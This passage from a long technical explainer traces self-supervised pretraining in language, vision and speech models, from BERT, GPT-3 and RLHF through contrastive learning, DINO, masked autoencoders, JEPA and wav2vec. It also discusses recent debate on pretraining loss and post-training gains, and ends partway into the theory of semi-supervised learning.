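A model that reads from left to right must predict "elephant" in "The elephant raised its trunk" before it has seen "trunk". This needlessly limits the model when the task is to classify a finished text. Simply letting every position use the words on both sides doesn't work, because the model can then see the word it has to predict.

Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google trained *BERT* (2018) to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict, replaced 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random word, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask token never appears in the target tasks, so a model that produced good features only for masked words would be of little use. They also trained BERT to judge whether two passages were consecutive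 in the source text. The training data was a collection of books plus English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, and the larger model had 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, BERT scored 80.5% after fine-tuning and GPT 72.8%. BERT was also larger and had more training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of masking. In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, Devlin and colleagues trained a version of the 12-layer BERT that read only from left to right, without the task about consecutive passages. Its accuracy on a sentiment test was 92.1%, almost the same as the standard model's 92.7%. On SQuAD, where the model has to mark the answer to a question inside a passage, the score dropped from 88.5 to 77.8. Removing only the task about consecutive passages lowered the SQuAD score by 0.6 points, so nearly all of the drop came from reading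 in one direction.

Devlin and colleagues also tried frozen features, as the 2007 work had. To find names of people and places in news text, they kept BERT unchanged and fed the outputs of its last four layers to a new recurrent network. This scored 96.1, against 96.4 for fine-tuning, so the representation needed hardly any adjustment for that task.

### From fine-tuning to prompts

Models trained by masked prediction learn good features but have no natural way to continue a text. Models trained to predict the next word can do this, and OpenAI's next two models relied on that ability. A user can write a *prompt*, a text whose sensible continuation is the answer, and the model may need no further training.

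In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved, then tested it on standard tasks without fine-tuning. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online write this before a summary. To get a translation, they listed pairs of English and French sentences and left the last pair unfinished.

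GPT-2's results were uneven. It scored 55 on a test of questions about a passage, about as well as some systems trained on the test's 127,000 labelled examples. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Translating English into French, it scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). Radford and colleagues had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data, so this poor result is not surprising.

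GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI compared three kinds of prompt without changing the model's weights. *Zero-shot* prompts contained only an instruction, *one-shot* prompts added one worked example, and *few-shot* prompts added several dozen on the tasks shown here.

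| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (accuracy) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Adding two-digit numbers (accuracy) | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers (accuracy) | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |

Including one example of two-digit addition in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 20 points. A single example can hardly have taught the model to add, so it presumably made clear what kind of answer was wanted. Examples in a prompt work partly by drawing on an ability the model already gained in pre-training. The ability to add depended heavily on the model's size. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only about half the time.

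Prompting did not yet match the best fine-tuned systems. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples in the prompt, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one SuperGLUE task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

Prompting is still transfer learning in the sense used since Bozinovski. The source task is next-word prediction and the target task is translation or arithmetic, but only the input changes between them. Classification doesn't need a separate classifier either. To sort film reviews, a program can put a review in the prompt and check whether the model gives more probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word.

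GPT-3 was an awkward tool, though, because a likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fixed much of this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to sample instructions.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same instruction, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings.
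3. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score, with the second model supplying the scores.

People preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The later training took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Developers call all training after pre-training *post-training*.

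### How this differs from the 2007 method

| | Self-taught learning, 2007 | GPT and BERT, 2018 | GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | A different source for most tasks, such as ten landscape photographs or 100,000 news articles | Thousands of books, plus Wikipedia for BERT | About 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |
| Objective | Rebuild the input from a sparse code | Predict the next token (GPT) or hidden tokens (BERT) | Predict the next token |
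| Depth | One layer of patterns | 12 or 24 layers | 96 layers |
| Pre-trained weights during the target task | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
| Labelled stage | Needed, to train a classifier | Needed, to fine-tune | Optional; a few examples can go in the prompt |

Raina and colleagues had matched a source to each target. The GPT researchers chose one source before they took up any of the tasks, which is closer to what the original proposal had promised. This was possible partly because of scale and partly because translation, arithmetic and sentiment analysis can all be written as English text, and so count as the same type of input. The web is also so broad that it may contain examples of the target tasks themselves, which weakens the comparison with using pictures of landscapes to help recognise elephants.

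GPT-3 returned to frozen weights. The 2007 group froze the dictionary because it was general and labels were few, whereas GPT-3 could often do a task without further training. Instruction training then brought labels back, but they teach the model to follow requests in general, so nobody has to collect a new set for each task.

The choice of source data still matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less computation the newer versions needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to roughly 44-fold. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large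 models, which have capacity to spare, and that better designs have been valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

### What a lower loss has meant

For years the laboratories kept the losses of their best models secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A base model is a model after pre-training and before any later training. Pachocki argued that later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and he proposed perplexity as a common measure for developers to use when deciding how fast to proceed.

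OpenAI measured the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. According to DoNews, GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. Differences this small are easy to underrate because the loss is averaged over every token, including the many that any competent model predicts correctly.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for the 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate. This break is surprising given *scaling laws*, the regular relations between loss and the size of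 a training run. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that ten times as much computation lowered the loss by only about 11%, so steady growth in computation should produce smaller and smaller absolute reductions in loss.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to OpenAI solving a problem in early 2026 that had made pre-training hard to scale up for about two years. On this account, two years of accumulated improvements and unused computing power then took effect almost together. This fits the timing well and implies that the steep line is a period of catching up, though a few months of data can't show whether that period has ended. An acceleration could also mean that researchers, perhaps with help from AI, have become much better at pre-training.

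The measurement uses a small sample, as OpenAI acknowledges. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other's into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Comparisons between companies are harder still, because their training data also differ.

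Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show which abilities a model has at that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the same article quotes, said that nobody had predicted what models would be able to do at each point on the scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, showed no break to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which may explain the mismatch.

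### How much comes from later training

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, though, and since 2024 reinforcement learning has done much more than make models' responses more polite. Reasoning models use it to learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

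Researchers can isolate the effect of later training by starting with one base model and changing only what follows pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it applied reinforcement learning alone to its base model DeepSeek-V3, mainly rewarding answers that a program could check. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no change in pre-training.

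OpenAI's models show a similar gap. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. Models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year.

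On OpenAI's chart, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. That is probably right about ability, but pre-training may still have improved if the later models reached a similar loss with much less computation, as Patel and Han's small-scale results suggest they could have. Base models that need less computation to run also make it more practical to generate the long outputs that reinforcement learning and reasoning need.

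For a number that covers many models, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, analysed 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the formula

capability score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

after correcting the losses for different tokenizers. The constant c shows how fast scores rise among models with equally good pre-training. It came out at 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the pace, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75%, would continue if pre-training stood still. The result was almost the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which eases the worry that OpenAI's use of code distorts its chart.

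Roughly half is the best general estimate, but it rests on a correlation in 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. It also treats everything that changed over time as an effect of release date. Epoch AI observes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Perhaps reinforcement learning mostly improved the kinds of work that developers trained for.

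The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives another reason to credit later training. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI, that would explain both changes without another cause.

These estimates treat the two stages as separate contributions, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pre-training as supplying knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. A 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues, which counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right, supports this view. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than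 their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that the base models already gave occasionally. For example, a base model that is right 5% of the time on a problem has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found an exception the same year. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that its base model had failed at every attempt.

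## Learning from images and sound without labels

Predicting a hidden word works partly because text is made of separate tokens from a fixed list, so a model can give every possible answer a probability. Images have no such list. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* that an image is a continuous and very repetitive grid of pixels with no unit comparable to a word. A model can fill in a missing patch of sky by copying the patch beside it, which teaches it very little.

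At first, researchers designed by hand puzzles for images, much as Ando and Zhang had done for text. Networks had to guess where one patch lay relative to another, put shuffled patches back in order or colour in grey photographs. Since about 2019, three general methods have largely replaced these puzzles: contrastive learning, self-distillation and masked prediction.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a photograph come from the same original:

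1. Take a batch of unlabelled photographs and make two "views" of each by cropping it at random, shifting its colours, blurring it or flipping it.
2. Run every view through the network and scale each list of features to length 1. The similarity of two views is then the dot product of their features, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Train the network to make the two views of one photograph more similar to each other than to views of other photographs.

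For a view a, its partner p and views n₁, n₂, … of other photographs, called negatives, the loss is

L = −ln [ exp(a · p / τ) / (exp(a · p / τ) + Σₖ exp(a · nₖ / τ)) ].

This is the same kind of loss as in next-word prediction, except that the network picks the right image from a list of candidates instead of the right word. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

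Suppose a and p are two views of an elephant photograph, the negatives show a rhino and a harbour, and τ is 0.5.

| Compared with a | Similarity | exp(similarity / τ) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same elephant photograph | 0.8 | 4.95 | 62% |
| Rhino | 0.3 | 1.82 | 23% |
| Harbour | 0.1 | 1.22 | 15% |

The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so the rhino moves away faster than the harbour. With τ at 0.1, the rhino would receive 88% of the push on the two negatives, up from 60%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images that are hardest to tell apart. If another photograph in the batch shows an elephant, the loss wrongly pushes it away too, because the network has no labels linking the two photographs.

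Contrastive learning works better with many negatives. *MoCo*, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook (2019), uses a queue of features from the last 65,536 images as negatives. A slowly updated copy of the network computes these features, so the older ones remain comparable with the newer ones. *SimCLR*, by Ting Chen and colleagues at Google (2020), uses the other images in the current batch, so a batch of 4,096 images gives each view 8,190 negatives.

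With a linear probe on ImageNet, the same standard network reached 60.6% accuracy when pretrained with MoCo and 69.3% with SimCLR. Training it on the labels gave 76.5%, which SimCLR matched only with a network four times as wide.

### How alterations decide what the features ignore

The choice of alterations strongly affects the results. When Chen and colleagues used random crops alone, a linear probe reached about 33% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding colour shifts raised this to about 56%. Two crops of one photograph usually contain a similar mix of colours, so the network can match them by colour without learning about shape. Shifting the colours at random prevents this.

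But shifting colours during pre-training also teaches the network to ignore colour. This is a problem for a botanist who wants to separate yellow crocuses from purple ones of the same shape. A colour shift may turn a yellow crocus purple in one view and leave it yellow in the other, and the loss is lower when the network gives both views the same features. If training succeeds completely, the two varieties end up with the same features, and a linear probe cannot separate them however many labels it gets. Tete Xiao and colleagues made the same point in 2021 about telling red cars from yellow ones.

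In *Position*, Lao (2026) notes that flipping an image from left to right doesn't change what most objects are, but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Contrastive learning also assumes that two crops of an image show the same thing. This holds for photographs with one main object, but one crop of a street scene may show a bus and another a tree.

SimCLR reduces the information lost in pre-training by adding a small extra network, which is discarded afterwards. The loss acts on the extra network's output, so the layer beneath can retain some of the information that the loss discourages. Chen and colleagues tested both layers by having a classifier predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. It was right 67.6% of the time with the features from the layer beneath and 25.6% with the extra network's output, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning can recover more, but only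 with enough labels to relearn what pre-training removed.

### Self-distillation

Contrastive learning needs negatives because a network could otherwise match every pair perfectly by giving all images the same features. Researchers call this *collapse*. In 2020, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind showed with *BYOL* that a network could learn good features without negatives by matching a slowly updated copy of itself. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and language, calls this self-distillation. The best-known version is *DINO*, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2021:

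1. Keep two networks of the same design, called the student and the teacher. After each training step, move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

   teacher ← λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student, with λ just below 1.

2. Give the two networks different views of the same photograph. Each network scores its view against a long list of *prototypes*, which act like classes that nobody has named.
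3. Turn the scores into probabilities. With t for the teacher's scores, s for the student's and c for the running average of the teacher's scores, the probabilities for prototype j are

   Pⱼ = exp((tⱼ − cⱼ)/τ_t) / Σₖ exp((tₖ − cₖ)/τ_t) for the teacher,

   Qⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ_s) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ_s) for the student.

4. Change only the student's weights, to reduce L = −Σⱼ Pⱼ ln Qⱼ.

Two details prevent collapse. Subtracting the average stops one prototype from getting the highest score for every image, because a prototype that always scores highly also has a high average. The teacher's lower temperature stops every prototype from getting the same probability. Suppose both networks give three prototypes the scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0 after the subtraction, with τ_t = 0.05 and τ_s = 0.1. The teacher then gives the first prototype a probability of 98% and the student 84%. The loss is 0.21, compared with 0.11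 if the probabilities matched, so training pushes the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's even though their scores are already the same.

This trains one set of features for the whole image. Tasks such as measuring the distance to each surface need *dense features*, a separate set for every patch. A companion loss called *iBOT* hides some patches from the student but not the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for those patches.

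Even with this addition, long training damaged the dense features. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *DINOv3*, found that accuracy on ImageNet kept rising throughout training, but the quality of the dense features fell after about 200,000 steps. Patches that had nothing to do with each other were acquiring similar features. Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares the student with an earlier version of the teacher:

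L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Each row of X_S holds the student's features for one patch, and X_G holds the earlier teacher's. The products list the similarity of every pair of patches. If an elephant patch and a sky patch had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier teacher and have 0.9 in the student, that entry adds 0.7², or 0.49, to the loss. The features can still change as long as the similarities stay roughly the same.

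Gram anchoring raised a segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. It may not work in every setting, though. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its effects depend on model size and on which earlier network serves as the reference. One version greatly improved point matching between views in a medium-sized model, but the improvement was inconsistent in a larger one.

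### Predicting missing pixels

Masked prediction is closest to BERT. In 2021, Kaiming He and colleagues published the *masked autoencoder*, or MAE. An image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 256 patches of 16 × 16. MAE hides about 75% of them at random, so an encoder sees only 64 patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the other 192. The loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

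L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the patches in M.

BERT hid 15% of its tokens, but hiding so little of an image would let the model fill the gaps by copying from neighbouring patches. The masked autoencoder (MAE) needs no negative examples, teacher network or colour shifts. It cannot collapse to giving the same output for every image, because that output would be wrong for nearly all of them.

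MAE's features worked less well when frozen. The largest standard MAE model reached 86.9% on ImageNet after fine-tuning but only 76.6% with a linear probe. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. In an MAE encoder with 32 layers, the best general features appeared as early as the 20th. They suspect that the decoder was too small to reconstruct the pixels by itself, so the encoder's last layers took over part of that job.

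*Pixio* has a deeper decoder than MAE and hides blocks of 4 × 4 patches, which are harder to fill in by copying. On a standard test of indoor depth estimation, with the encoder frozen and a small network trained on top, its typical error was 0.268 metres, compared with 0.465 for MAE and 0.320 for a slightly larger DINOv3 model. Predicting pixels can therefore produce strong frozen features, at least for geometry.

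### Predicting features instead

The *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, also hides part of the input but predicts features of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, proposed it in 2022. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a group that included LeCun, applied it to video in *V-JEPA 2*. The loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁.

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with blocks missing. The encoder E computes features of what remains. The predictor P uses these features, together with markers Δ for the missing positions, to predict the features of the missing blocks. The target features come from Ē, a slowly updated copy of E that sees the whole clip. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target features, written as double bars with a 1. Training changes E and P but doesn't adjust Ē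 directly, because otherwise the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to make all features the same.

*VJEPA* (2026) notes that an early version for still images learned features without hand-crafted altered views, such as copies with shifted colours. The method still depends on the choice of which blocks to hide, but that choice does not teach the network to ignore colour.

The slow copy is a makeshift way to prevent collapse, and *LeJEPA* (2025) does without it. Instead, a second term in the loss pushes the features towards the same bell-shaped spread in every direction, so the model can't give every image the same features. The method takes about 50 lines of code, and training was stable on a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

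### Results against models trained on labels and captions

The main alternatives now are models trained on captions. OpenAI's *CLIP* (2021) uses the contrastive loss above, but pairs each image with its own caption from the web and uses other images' captions as negatives. Nobody writes these captions for training, although they do contain human descriptions.

Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen DINOv3 features with those of the strongest caption-trained models. ObjectNet is a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The ADE20k score measures how well predicted regions, such as "wall" or "tree", overlap the true ones. The last column gives the error in estimating depth indoors.

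| Model | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ADE20k score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 42.7 | 0.494 m |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 38.9 | 0.590 m |
| DINOv2 (2023) | Images | 87.3% | 66.4% | 49.5 | 0.372 m |
| DINOv3 (2025) | Images | 88.4% | 79.0% | 55.9 | 0.309 m |

Image-only training has therefore almost closed the gap in naming objects and is far ahead on dense tasks. Captions rarely mention where things are or how far away, so training on them does little to make a model represent either. A model trained on billions of labelled images reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet, though under a slightly different procedure.

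These models also differ in their training images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* by training both kinds of model on the same 2 billion web images, using DINOv2's method on the images alone and CLIP's on the images with captions. They then connected each frozen vision model to the same language model and asked the combined models questions about pictures.

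At 2 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0 across 16 tests and the image-only models averaged 50.8. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, and the image-only models were ahead from 5 billion. Captions seem to help a smaller model learn faster, but a large enough model can learn without them. The language model still supplied all the words, and image-only models cannot sort pictures into named classes without later training that links them to text.

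Models trained on captions fall furthest behind self-taught ones on video. Assran and colleagues tested frozen features on Something-Something v2, a set of clips in which the movement matters more than the objects, such as whether a hand pushes something or lifts it. V-JEPA 2, which learns without captions, reached 77.3%, while the caption-trained Perception Encoder reached 55.4%. On ImageNet, Perception Encoder led by 87.6% to 85.1%. The gap on motion is probably smaller than 22 points, though, since Siméoni and colleagues measured 73.8% for V-JEPA 2 and 69.0% for Perception Encoder with a different set-up.

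Newer models mostly improve dense features. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, with a reported depth error of 0.307 metres using a linear probe, about the same as DINOv3's. *LingBot-Vision*, by Fu and colleagues, always hides the patches that contain the edges of objects, because neighbouring patches give little clue to what is in them. With a billion parameters, it estimated indoor depth better than DINOv3, which has nearly seven billion. Sparse coding also found edges in 1996, but it learned them from the data, without researchers building their importance into the training as they did for LingBot-Vision.

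### Who chose the images

The image-only models learn without labels, but people still decide what goes into the training data. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* gives the first DINO model's training set as 1 million images and DINOv2's as 142 million. DINO used ImageNet itself, where people had chosen every photograph to show a particular kind of object. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images and built the training set from three parts:

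- They grouped the images by their DINOv2 features and sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion.
- They searched the collection for images similar to those in chosen datasets.
- They added public datasets directly. One batch in ten came from ImageNet alone.

They also trained smaller-scale versions on different data to see how much this mattered.

| Training data | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2021 (plant and animal species) |
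|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram images | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Sampled evenly from groups | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Similar to chosen datasets | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Selection added 2.4 points on ImageNet and almost 17 on species, which are presumably rare on Instagram. So DINOv3 is strong partly because people decided in advance which subjects would matter. Its ImageNet result is also partly semi-supervised, in the terms used for the 2007 experiments, because the unlabelled data included ImageNet's own images.

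Yang and colleagues object that this kind of selection improves test scores but may leave a model fragile on different data. They trained Pixio on 2 billion web images with lighter selection. An earlier version of the model reconstructed every image, and images with larger errors were more likely to enter the training set. This removed many plain product photographs without reference to a test. Pixio did worse than DINOv2 and DINOv3 on one test with driving scenes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the more than one million street images in DINOv2's training data.

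Assran and colleagues pre-trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million samples, totalling over a million hours of video. They selected most of the YouTube clips for their similarity to a few standard video datasets, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. They also included clips from Something-Something v2, but kept the test videos out of the YouTube collection.

Fan and colleagues raised an image-only model's score for reading text and charts from 26.8 to 40.4 by changing only which images it trained on. They kept the 1.3% of their images that contained charts, tables or documents, and trained on those repeatedly. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 36.1. The image-only model never received a caption, but language still influenced its training, because a model that understands language had picked out the images and the makers of the full collection had used captions to assemble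 it.

Lao argues that even unselected web images reflect human choices. Photographers put the subject in the centre, and an image search for cups returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. Lao accepts the use of such regularities but wants researchers to state them, since "unsupervised" now covers methods with very different assumptions. On this view, the ten landscape images used in 2007 were a purer test of learning from unrelated data than any test at today's scale.

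### Speech

*wav2vec 2.0*, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, combines masking with the contrastive loss. A network turns the recording into one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. The method hides some of these and rounds each one to an entry in a learned list of sound units. A transformer reads what remains and must pick the right unit for each gap. As *A Unified Denoising and Adaptation Framework for Self-Supervised Bengali Dialectal ASR* (2025) explains, the wrong answers are units from the same recording, so the network cannot succeed just by recognising the speaker's voice or the background noise. For a gap at time t, the loss is

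L = −ln [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ_q exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ],

where cₜ is the transformer's output, qₜ is the right unit, κ is a temperature and the sum runs over the right unit and 100 wrong ones. A smaller second term encourages the network to use the whole list of units.

Baevski and colleagues pre-trained a speech recognition model on 53,000 hours of unlabelled English audiobooks and then fine-tuned it on transcribed speech. With ten minutes of transcripts, the model got 4.8% of the words wrong on clear recordings. With one hour, it beat the best earlier system trained on 100 hours. Using all 960 hours of transcripts lowered the error to 1.8%.

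The result with ten minutes of transcribed speech depends on a language model, trained on text, that chose likely sequences of words. Without it, the error was about 40%. The network had learned to distinguish sounds from the unlabelled audio, but ten minutes of transcribed speech was far too little to teach it English spelling. The unlabelled recordings were audiobooks, like the test recordings, so the experiment was close to semi-supervised learning.

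*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) applies the method at much larger scale, describing a wav2vec 2.0 model with 7 billion parameters that learned from 4.3 million hours of speech in more than 1,600 languages. Most of these languages have no large transcribed collections. The main alternative is to train on transcripts from the web, as OpenAI did with *Whisper*. But related unlabelled recordings can make up for a lack of transcripts. *Efficient ASR for Low-Resource Languages* (Bandarupalli, Akkiraju and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model pre-trained on unlabelled Persian, Arabic and Urdu speech. It beat Whisper's 1.5-billion-parameter version on Persian with far less labelled data, and was competitive on the other two languages.

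Researchers also use unlabelled speech to produce labels. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) describes systems for five Arabic dialects trained with self-supervised learning and a limited set of human transcripts. These systems then transcribe a much larger speech collection, and other models train on those transcripts.

### Should models predict features or raw data?

LeCun argues for predicting features rather than pixels because some details of the world are unpredictable, such as every blade of grass in a field, an example from Assran and colleagues. Suppose a pixel in the grass is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1). The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and the average loss is still 0.25 however much the model has learned about fields. A model that predicts pixels uses capacity on such details. A model that predicts features can represent the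 patch as grass, ignore the position of each blade and use its capacity for things it can predict, such as where a moving ball will go.

LeCun makes a related argument against learning mainly from text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as a large language model is trained on. Like Hinton's rough estimate, this measures the amount of sensory data without showing how much of it is useful. LeCun also argues that errors build up when a model generates one word at a time. If each word had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, a 100-word answer would be sound only 37% of the time.

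The best evidence for feature prediction comes from robots. Assran and colleagues added a second network to V-JEPA 2 that predicts how the features of a scene will change after a robot arm moves, and trained it on 62 hours of robot video. The robot chooses movements by comparing their predicted results with a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed a cup in 8 of 10 attempts and a box in 5 of 10. The same procedure with a model that generates video failed every attempt at both tasks, and took 4 minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for feature prediction. These tests were small, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before one worked well.

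Yang and colleagues argue for predicting pixels instead, because feature-based methods need a way to prevent collapse, and each way builds in assumptions about what the model should ignore, whereas pixels are the same for every method. Ignoring detail can also hurt performance when the detail matters. When Fan and colleagues trained MAE on web images, it was better than their DINOv2-style models at reading text and charts, where a few pixels can distinguish one letter from another, but worse at other kinds of question.

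The success of language models is stronger evidence against LeCun's claims about words. His argument that errors compound depends on a model never noticing a mistake, but reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, and DeepSeek's gains in mathematics came from training a model to write much longer answers. Errors also compound in feature prediction, and Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's errors grew as it predicted further ahead. They had to connect it to a language model, which had learned by predicting words, before it could answer questions about videos.

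## When unlabelled data of another kind can help, in theory

Sparse coding, next-word prediction and DINO all begin by learning about inputs alone. A classifier needs to know how the label y depends on the input x. Probability theory keeps the two apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

Unlabelled data give information about P(x), the distribution of the inputs, but classification depends on P(y | x). P(x) need not contain any information about P(y | x), so every proof that unlabelled data help has to assume some link between them. Self-taught learning requires a second link, between the unlabelled inputs and the task's inputs, because the two come from different distributions.

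### How little unlabelled data guarantee by themselves

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) considered the unrealistic case of a learner that is given P(x) exactly, as if it had seen infinitely many unlabelled examples from the task itself. They worked out how many labels this saves in the worst case, when the true rule can be any member of a given family.

In the simplest family, each input is a number, and the label is 1 up to some unknown threshold and 0 above it. An ordinary learner can put its threshold at the largest example labelled 1. To get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

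ln(1/δ) / ε

labels. A learner that knows P(x) can instead put the threshold between the largest 1 and the smallest 0, with half of the probability in that gap on each side. It needs at most

(ln(1/δ) + ln 2) / 2ε.

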